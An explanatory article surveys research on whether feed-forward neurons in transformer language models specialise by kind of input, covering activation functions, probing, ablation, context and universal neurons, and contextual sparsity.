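# Do feed-forward neurons in language models specialise by kind of input?

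## What a feed-forward neuron is and what it would mean for one to specialise

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all such models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, and a feed-forward neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. The fairly small 16-layer model studied in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) has 65,536 of these neurons, 4,096 in each layer. According to the paper, feed-forward layers contain two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

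Only some of these neurons respond strongly to any one token, and different texts activate different ones. This might mean that different neurons handle different kinds of input, such as French or program code. Whether they do matters to researchers who want to understand models by looking inside them, and to engineers who want to skip the neurons that a given input does not need. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "specialise", which is used for at least four different claims.

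### Where the neurons sit

The usual picture of how the layers connect comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues call the running version of this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Within each block the attention layer goes first and the feed-forward layer (FFN) second. With x for the stream vector, and leaving out a rescaling step:

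x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Unlike the feed-forward layer, attention also uses the vectors of other tokens. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum of the starting vector and each layer's contribution. This is convenient for anyone trying to take a model apart, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, because it lets them study one contribution at a time. The same move works one level down. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, write the feed-forward layer itself as a sum over its n neurons. Without the constant terms:

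FFN(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₙ(x)·vₙ

Here vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, which is fixed after training, and aᵢ(x) is its activation, a single number that the neuron's input weights determine from x. So only the amount of its output vector that the neuron adds can vary from token to token, and it adds nothing when its activation is zero. Geva and colleagues compare this to a memory, with the input weights as a key that matches some pattern and the output vector as the value stored under it.

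### When a neuron fires

In the original design the activation is

aᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x)

where wᵢ is the neuron's vector of input weights and wᵢ·x is the dot product: multiply matching entries and add them up. The dot product is positive when x points roughly the same way as wᵢ. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, passes positive values through and turns everything else into exactly zero. "Firing" then has an exact meaning, a non-zero activation, and nobody has to choose a cutoff. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) gives this as its reason for studying ReLU models. Counting this way, Geva and colleagues found that a typical input fires between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer.

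Most current models do something else. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out gated layers, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is the product of two readings of the stream. In the most common version, SwiGLU:

aᵢ(x) = Swish(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z it is close to z. For negative z it is small and negative, about −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.0005 at z = −10. With the same number of parameters, Shazeer's SwiGLU model predicted held-out text slightly better than the ReLU model (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have since largely replaced ungated layers, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use SwiGLU.

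This complicates any count of firing neurons, because a gated activation is almost never exactly zero. It can also be large and negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "when" as the next word through negative activations and suppresses it through positive ones. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, give two ways to decide whether a neuron is active, by whether its value is above zero or by its absolute size. The above-zero rule would count the "when" neuron as inactive whenever it promotes "when". Absolute size seems safer for gated layers, but it still needs a threshold.

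One way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to choose it by its effect on the model's performance. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. Suppose a layer of five neurons has activations 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10 in absolute value. With p = 0.8, the rule keeps the 5 and the −3 and zeroes the other three, a sparsity of 60%. They define the critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model retains at least 99% of its performance. This varies considerably from task to task, and would also change with a different tolerance. The percentage of neurons firing in a gated model therefore measures something different from the percentage in a ReLU model, and comparing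 the two directly is risky.

### Four neurons that nobody trained

Take a ReLU layer with a two-number stream and four neurons, and write in the input weights by hand.

| Neuron | Input weights | Activation for input (2, −1) | Activation for input (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The first input activates neurons 1 and 4, and the second activates neurons 2 and 3. These two sets do not overlap, even though the layer has not been trained and has no task to divide among its neurons.

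If each neuron's output vector equals its input weights, the layer copies every input. For example, the output for (2, −1) is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, −1), which is (2, −1) again. Switching off neurons 1 and 4 wipes out the copy of (2, −1) and leaves the copy of (−1, 3) untouched. This does not show that the layer has specialised parts, because the input (2, 3) fires neuron 1 from that pair and neuron 2 from the pair that copies (−1, 3).

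In a thin sense, neuron 1 detects inputs whose first number is positive. Every ReLU neuron divides the possible inputs in this way, even if its weights are random. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* puts the share of non-zero activations in a randomly initialised ReLU network at around 50%, and which half fires depends on the input. Trained networks fire a much smaller share, which needs explaining, but different inputs would fire different neurons even in a network that had learned nothing. A neuron specialises only if its dividing line matches, across many examples, a kind of input that people can identify independently, such as French text.

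### Four claims and the test for each

To call a neuron a French neuron is to say at least that it is selective, firing more for French than for other text. Researchers can test this by running labelled text through the model and comparing the neuron's activations. Zhang and colleagues ranked sentences by the neuron's highest activation in each one, then computed the average precision, which is high when sentences of the right kind are concentrated near the top of the ranking. Their kinds of input included sentences that use a word in one of its senses rather than another. They reported the best neuron in each layer, and the best of several thousand candidates can score high by chance. They also repeated the search in randomly initialised models, and the trained models scored significantly higher.

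A different claim is that one can decode the kind of input from the activations. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations and then tried on new text. A probe can combine thousands of weak signals, so it can succeed even when no single neuron is selective. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a case from neuroscience in which researchers could still decode the task at hand from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective cells. In the four-neuron layer, decoding is perfect because subtracting activation 3 from activation 1, and activation 4 from activation 2, gives back the input exactly.

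A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information it finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but exchanging those vectors no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes recovered little, yet exchanging the vectors flipped the answer. One way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove what a probe found and see whether the model gets worse at its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises earlier work of this kind, which found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters.

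Necessity is the claim that the model needs the neuron in order to handle French. It calls for ablation: switch the neuron off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and measure how much performance on French suffers. Removing any set of neurons may do some harm, so the comparison has to be with a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn this into a formula:

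necessity = (accuracy with the random set off − accuracy with the chosen set off) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model gets 90% right, the random ablation leaves 80% and the chosen one 45%, necessity is 35/90, or about 0.39.

A low score is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that differs between inputs. Redundancy has a similar effect. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used a probe on the older language model BERT to recognise machine-written text, then replaced the activations of the 53 to 92 most useful of 9,216 units with averages. On GPT-4's text the probe lost 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, against 0.01 for random units, and the result was just as negative for five of the six text generators. This shows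 what the probe needed, which is not quite the same as what BERT needed. High scores can also mislead, because a sudden intervention can disrupt downstream components that have little to do with the function in question. Hu and colleagues compare this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but the birds recover from the deficit caused by permanent damage to the same region.

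There may also be a limit to how finely one can measure a neuron's importance. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by their importance for reasoning on two separate halves of the data and checked whether the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of about 100. The model had 8,960 neurons in each layer, so it is perhaps unsurprising that a single neuron makes no measurable difference. Most useful necessity tests are therefore tests of groups.

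The strongest claim is that the neuron handles French and nothing else. To test it, researchers check what else activates the neuron and what else gets worse when they ablate it (switch it off). A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on each of them. Li and Subramani ablated sets of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They compared how far accuracy on a task fell when they ablated that task's own components with the average fall when they ablated those of other tasks. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing the sets and 5.4 with another. The components mattered for nearly every task. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a more selective effect in GPT-2. Ablating neurons that were selective for one sense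 of an ambiguous word raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and changed it by −0.10 on sentences with the other sense. Even so, such tests can only rule out the other functions that researchers thought to test.

### Other units, and four views

Researchers debating this question often discuss two alternatives to the single neuron, the expert and the learned feature. A Mixture-of-Experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and chooses a few of them for each token. Zhang and colleagues also group the neurons of an ordinary model into experts after training, without changing what the model computes. A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers find these directions by training a second network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) to reproduce a model's activations, or a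 layer's output, from a few directions at a time.

Researchers broadly hold one of four views about what the firing patterns show:

- Single neurons detect recognisable kinds of input, as Geva and colleagues concluded from the texts that fired theirs most strongly.
- Each input uses its own small set of neurons, which together give nearly the full model's output (contextual sparsity), whether or not any one of them has a job that a person could describe.
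- Neurons form groups with a shared function, and it is the group that specialises, a position that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defends with ablations across 46 tasks.
- Neurons are the wrong unit to read, because models store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several of them (superposition), and learned features are a better place to look.

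## The view that single neurons detect recognisable kinds of input

If someone rotated the coordinates of a language model's residual stream and adjusted every weight to match, the model would compute essentially the same thing, so there is no reason for any one entry of the stream vector to mean something by itself. Inside a feed-forward layer, adjusting the weights generally cannot compensate for a rotation, because activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, both give this as a reason to expect meaningful properties of text to line up with single neurons. To test whether they do, researchers have read the text that fires a neuron most strongly, recorded every occasion on which it fires, compared separately trained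 models and, less often, switched the neuron off.

### The text that fires a neuron most strongly

Geva and colleagues tested their account of keys and values on 160 neurons, 10 chosen at random from each layer of their 16-layer model. They ran the model over its whole training set, more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, and recorded each neuron's activation after every word of every sentence. For each neuron, they gave the 25 sentence openings with the highest activations to a graduate student in language processing, who looked for patterns shared by at least three of the openings. The student labelled each pattern as shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a repeated topic).

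The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the openings fitted at least one pattern. One neuron in layer 1 fired most strongly for openings that ended in "substitutes", one in layer 6 for military passages that ended in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 for passages about television shows with no wording in common. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones dominated layers 10 to 16. In a further test that needed no human judgement, Geva and colleagues deleted the first, the last or a random token from each of 1,600 neurons' top 50 openings and measured how much the activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, as expected if neurons there respond to topics rather than final words.

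An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't fit well with the idea that each neuron detects one kind of input. The patterns can also be less meaningful than they look. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 openings ended in "press", but some were about journalists and others about pressing a button in a video game. And 25 openings is a tiny sample. A neuron that fires on 10% of tokens, the low end of the range for this model, fires about 10 million times over the training set. The students therefore saw roughly one firing in 400,000, and only the strongest ones.

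Geva and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, which ranks the tokens by how strongly the neuron promotes them. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that followed the opening that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, a small minority but far more than the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one of the best cases, the output vector of a neuron in layer 15 most strongly promotes "part", and 92% of the neuron's top 50 openings continued with that word, as in "owing in large part".

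Even on this account, the layer's prediction depends on neurons in combination. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When it did match a neuron's, the predicted word was often a very common one such as "the", or the input was very short. Geva and colleagues did not switch any neurons off, so they measured how selective each neuron is when it is most active, not what the model would lose without it.

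### Every firing counted: tokens and positions

Voita and colleagues avoided relying on a neuron's strongest activations by recording only whether it fired, not how strongly. They studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopaedia text, mathematics, online discussion and code, and used more than 20 million tokens to count the neurons that never fire.

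These "dead" neurons made up over 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter model. They appeared only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The other neurons in the same layers fired rarely. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as individual words, which are few enough for a large model to dedicate neurons to some of them, while later layers deal with finer meanings, which are too numerous for that. A dead neuron might still respond to something too rare to occur in 20 million tokens, which would fit the same explanation.

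They count a neuron as a token detector only if at most five tokens account for at least 95% of its firings and it fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons met both conditions. Each neuron's tokens were mostly variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. The detectors in each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, and together they covered over 10,000. These neurons are about as selective as neurons get, but they make up only about 0.2% of the model's feed-forward neurons, of which there are 36,864 in each of 64 layers.

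Unexpectedly, for over 80% of token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that activate the neuron. The "weather" neuron in layer 5, for example, promotes plausible next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current word from the residual stream while predicting the next one. They inferred this from the weights and did not ablate the neurons to test whether the word then remained.

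Other neurons respond to position in the text, whatever the text is about. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between firing and position:

I = (1/T) · Σₚ [ fₚ · log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) · log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048), fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and one that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted any neuron scoring above 0.05 as positional. In the second layer of the smallest model, they found ten neurons that fire in regular bands of positions. Each neuron's bands are shifted slightly from the next neuron's, so together the ten cover the whole text. In models with 6.7 billion parameters or more, no neurons fired in such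 bands, and firing depended less strictly on position.

Position neurons are easy to interpret, but they fit badly with Geva and colleagues' account, in which every key matches a pattern in the text and every value suggests next words. Small design choices also affect how neurons respond. The 350-million-parameter OPT model rescales the residual stream after each layer, while the other OPT models rescale it before. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not show the same sparse response to particular tokens.

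Early-layer neurons look much less specialised in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, who searched the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with a smooth activation function) for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound terms, such as "social security" or "prime factors", but not to either of its words in other contexts. Many neurons separated a term from its near misses almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model fires for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

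The model can still recognise "social security", because three such neurons in one layer all respond to it and share few other triggers. The sum of their activations separated the term almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This works well for word sequences because only one sequence of a given length can end at any token, so the many sequences that a neuron responds to never interfere with one another. Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of this arrangement in the weights. Large input weights were combined with strongly negative biases (constant terms that keep a neuron inactive unless its input is strong), and this pattern was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

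These findings are compatible with the token detectors in OPT, because a model can have a few thousand neurons that detect single words and many more that respond to a mix of unrelated phrases. But the Pythia result is probably the typical case for early neurons, so most of them would be hard to interpret one by one.

### Neurons for a language, a programming language or a type of document

The best evidence for the single-neuron view concerns broader properties of a text, such as the language it is in. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these with sparse probes. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k of a layer's neurons:

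score = b + w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ, with at most k of the weights w non-zero

With k = 1, the probe has to pick the one neuron that best separates, say, French from everything else. Choosing the best k neurons out of thousands is a hard search problem, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then either solved the remaining problem exactly, for small k, or repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. They did this for over 100 properties in seven models. Their measure of success was the F1 score:

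F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive calls that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches.

Single neurons detected languages, programming languages and types of document very well. These are called context neurons because they stay active through text of one kind. The probes used activations averaged over a whole passage, so a neuron that fired only on French nouns could have been mistaken for one that detects French in general. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activation on every token. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. The researchers suggest that context neurons serve partly to tell such cases apart.

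They then set the activation of individual context neurons to zero and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and barely changed in others. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. That is a large effect for one neuron, and it is evidence that the neuron is necessary for its context and somewhat exclusive to it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised the loss by only 0.2%.

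Model size also affected how well single neurons matched a property, but the direction of the effect varied by property. Some properties, including facts about people, had their own neuron only in larger models. Results for parts of speech looked similar at every size. Other properties seemed to split across several neurons as models grew. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalised for emphasis online. The probe for the broad property then does worse in the larger model, even though the neurons are more specialised.

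A neuron can also have a good F1 score and the wrong label. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles explained less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are so rare in a random sample of other text that they barely affect the score. Neurons that identified athletes in particular sports responded to the sport in general, apart from the "hockey" neuron, which seems to be a Canada neuron. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many code neurons stop firing inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues believe that their context neurons are monosemantic, but stress that this is hard to prove, because someone would have to define French precisely and then search billions of tokens for a rare second trigger.

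### How one German neuron formed

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, shows how a model comes to depend on such a neuron. The researchers searched copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, saved at successive points in its training, for single neurons that could tell German from English in the proceedings of the European Parliament. They found 229 neurons that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point. Most gained this ability around checkpoint 10, when the model's predictions in both languages were improving quickly, and had lost it by about checkpoint 15.

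Quirke and colleagues ablated each neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, then measured the loss on German. For most of the 229, this had no noticeable effect, so a neuron can respond selectively to a kind of input without the model needing it. The exception was a neuron in layer 3, which separated the two languages with an F1 of 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Ablating it raised the loss on German by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100.

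The neuron was therefore a good detector well before it became important to the model. To find out what had changed, Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct effect from its indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but held all later layers at their activations from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the final scores could change. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and gave the later layers their activations from an ablated run. Both effects were large. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and it also enables later layers to complete German phrases.

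Quirke and colleagues studied the phrase completion on 189 three-token sequences. When the model first learned these sequences, it could predict them without the German neuron, but by the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on them. This growing dependence is puzzling because the model's predictions of the sequences had hardly improved in between. They speculate that relying on the neuron stops the phrase detectors from firing by mistake on other languages. They had picked sequences for which the neuron's indirect effect was large, so the result does not apply to German phrases in general. The German neuron had a clear role, but the phrase detectors it worked with did not correspond to single neurons and had to be interpreted in another way.

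### Finding context neurons from the weights

All of these searches depend on which text researchers run through the model. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found a way to do most of the search using the model's weights instead, at least in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The layer's attention has several parallel parts, called heads, which each produce a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. A token's weight in that average is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. That sum depends on the whole text, so researchers normally can't work out one token's contribution in isolation.

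Six of the heads spread their attention widely and are not very sensitive to which words they attend to. For these, the sum stays fairly stable. Gibson takes its value from a single ordinary passage, the calibration text, and treats it as fixed. What the surrounding text contributes to the input of neuron j then becomes a simple sum:

context inputⱼ ≈ Σᵢ posᵢ · cⱼ(tokenᵢ)

Here posᵢ depends only on the token's position, and cⱼ can be computed for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting the vocabulary by cⱼ shows which context tokens raise the neuron's activation and which lower it. For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Labour", and the bottom includes "color", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, and it did not fire on the calibration text.

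Gibson found hundreds of neurons like this. Across 1,000 web texts, the approximate contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones. They were less accurate for text with an unusual proportion of words like "the" and "of", such as the Bible. Because the method does not start from top-activating examples, its results are less likely to reflect an accident of the dataset instead of a property of the model. However, the method predicts only one part of the neuron's input, and Gibson did not ablate the neurons to see what the model uses them for. The method also relies on the way GPT-2 encodes position. Many newer models rotate their attention vectors according to position, and Gibson found these models considerably harder to analyse.

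### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron's role were an accident of training, a second model trained from a different random start should not have the same neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, checked this in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. (Neurons with counterparts in other models, which some researchers call Rosetta neurons, had already turned up in image models.) They ran 100 million tokens through each model and, for every neuron in one model, looked for the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most closely. To allow for chance matches, they subtracted a baseline:

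excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

If neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the layer, the random mixtures would match just as well and the excess would be near zero. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5, the cutoff for calling a neuron universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, and it is unclear whether the share falls as models grow.

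The universal neurons were mostly easy to interpret. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally activate very strongly, as expected of a detector for one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a given label explains. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word. Others respond to an initial letter (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), to the previous token, to grammatical features such as negation or plurals, or to topics such as medicine or places in Japan. These labels are more reliable than labels based on the top few examples because they are based on activations across the whole dataset.

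Some universal neurons are easier to understand by their effect on the output than by the input that activates them. In the second half of the network, many raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of such a set become more common, and they fire most often when the next token belongs to the set. Gurnee and colleagues think the two kinds together make the prediction better calibrated. When they forced up the activation of one neuron in the final layer, the model's final rescaling step shrank all the scores towards each other, which made the prediction less certain but barely affected which token scored highest. Deleting another neuron's output from the input to one attention head made that head attend less to the start of the text, where heads seem to attend when they have nothing to contribute.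 These interventions are good causal evidence, but they cover only a handful of neurons, and they show neurons adjusting confidence or turning down an attention head rather than detecting a kind of input.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, ablated universal neurons on a larger scale. In five GPT-2 Small models, the universal share rose from 4.7% of neurons a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three-quarters, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, with the first layer accounting for a disproportionate part of the damage. Setting all the other neurons to zero reportedly changed the predictions very little, which would mean that GPT-2 Small hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons. That is hard to believe without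 a replication. The study measured the effect on text in general, so it doesn't test whether each universal neuron matters for its own kind of input.

Gurnee and colleagues concluded that looking for neurons that recur is a good way to find interpretable ones. But because only 1% to 5% of neurons recurred, they also concluded that the single neuron is probably the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does.

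### Gated neurons

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models without gates. Gerstner and Schütze set out to describe the neurons of 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, by comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes. They used the cosine between weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. With g for the gate weights, u for the other input weights and v for the output vector, and 0.5 as the cutoff for a clear similarity, this gives six classes:

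| | v lies along g (either sign) | v does not lie along g |
|---|---|---|
| v points the same way as u | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| v points the opposite way to u | depletion | conditional depletion |
| v is roughly perpendicular to u | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. The conditional versions add or remove one direction when the gate detects a different one. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 half do. Over 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers and the last layers tend towards depletion. By contrast, the OPT neurons that remove the current word are in the early layers, so findings about older models may not carry over to gated ones.

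Since this sorting uses only the weights, it covers every neuron and requires no text. But it describes how a neuron transforms its input, not which kind of text activates it. To study that, Gerstner and Schütze looked at top-activating examples for six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B. One activates when "review" is already a likely next word and makes it more likely. In several others, the two sets of input weights are nearly perpendicular but seem to check for the same concept. This "double checking" makes a detector more precise. A neuron whose two input vectors were both (1, 0) would have a positive activation whenever the first number in its input was clearly positive, whereas one with (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do so only when both numbers were positive (ignoring the small leak through a negative gate). Gerstner and Schütze chose the six neurons because they expected them to be interpretable,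 and left ablation to future work.

Top-activating examples are also less informative in gated models, because each of the two readings can be positive or negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting such neurons, shows the strongest examples separately for each of the four sign combinations. One neuron in OLMo's last layer has output weights that correspond to "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate reading is positive and its other reading negative, and the strongest examples come before words such as "meanwhile" and "instead". The examples make the connection with "again" clear only when both readings are negative, as with "once" in "once again", which happens 17% of the time. These activations are small, so a list of the neuron's strongest examples overall would have left them out.

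Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, show that such small activations add up. At any given token, between 62% and 83% of the gates in the ten gated models they studied had a reading of zero or below. Swish is slightly negative below zero, so when a gate's reading is negative, a neuron whose output vector points along its input weights subtracts a little of whatever it reads. Summed over thousands of neurons, this shrinks an average direction in the stream by 15% to 46%, whatever that direction represents. The "again" neuron may well do something specific with its gate closed, but a list of the inputs that fire these neurons would not reveal their collective effect.

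A neuron, gated or not, may also have several readable roles at once. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into "channels", each associated with its own set of tokens. The researchers prompted a model to generate text from a neuron's output vector, then removed one channel at a time. Removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent. This test measures what a model can read out of the vector when prompted, which may differ from what the neuron contributes in ordinary text. If the result carries over to ordinary text, researchers can still interpret neurons individually, but many neurons will need more than one label.

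## The view that each input uses its own small set of neurons

Engineers can speed up a language model by skipping the neurons it doesn't need for the current token, without knowing what any neuron detects. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that for any input, a small set of feed-forward neurons and attention heads gives nearly the same output as the full model, and that this set differs from input to input. They called this contextual sparsity.

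### Running the model twice

If the model keeps only some of a layer's neurons, the error in the layer's output is whatever the other neurons would have added. The question is how few neurons the model can keep before that error matters.

Liu and colleagues tested this on OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters by running every input through the model twice. During the first pass, they recorded which heads and neurons had outputs with a large norm. For a neuron, this is |aᵢ(x)|·‖vᵢ‖, the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. During the second pass, the model used only the recorded heads and neurons. On average, this left out up to 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads for a given token, and the model still performed about as well as before on language modelling and on tasks such as question answering. OPT-175B has twice as many parameters in its feed-forward layers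 as in its attention layers, so the weighted average of these two figures is 90%, but Liu and colleagues put the total at around 85%. Skipping that much could in principle make the model about seven times faster.

The result for neurons is less surprising than it looks because OPT uses ReLU, so leaving out a neuron that does not fire changes nothing. According to the description of the same finding in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (Dong, Chen and Chi, 2024), fewer than 5% of OPT-175B's feed-forward neurons have non-zero values for a given token. If so, the second pass does almost the same arithmetic as the first, and the experiment is closer to counting firing neurons than to testing what the model needs. Attention heads have no such cutoff at zero, and Liu and colleagues found the result for heads more surprising.

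They also checked that different examples use different sets, so the parts unused for one example can't be permanently deleted. Keeping a random subset of neurons instead damaged the model badly, so the choice of neurons matters. But the two-pass test shows only that the recorded set is sufficient for a token. The set may still include neurons whose removal would barely affect the output.

### Predicting the set before computing it

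The two-pass test saves no time, because the first pass is a full run of the model. To save time, a system has to predict which neurons will fire before computing their activations. Liu and colleagues treated this as a search for the neurons whose input weights have a large dot product with the current stream vector, since those neurons fire strongly. For the input (2, −1), a perfect search over the four untrained neurons described earlier would return neurons 1 and 4.

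Standard search methods can find the neurons that each input needs. With one of them, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model skipped 90% of its feed-forward neurons, and its perplexity on web text rose only from 14.2 to 14.4. But these methods are much too slow. In OPT-175B, a feed-forward layer takes 0.2 milliseconds to compute, and the two methods that Liu and colleagues considered took more than 4 and more than 10 milliseconds just to choose the neurons.

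They replaced the search with a small two-layer network for each block. To train it, they ran the full model on 500 samples of web text and labelled each neuron, for each token, by whether its output exceeded a threshold. The small network learned to predict these labels from the stream vector. Waiting for a prediction at every layer would still cause delays, so the system predicts one layer ahead while the current layer is running. This works because the stream changes little from one layer to the next. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, the vectors entering neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of around 0.99.

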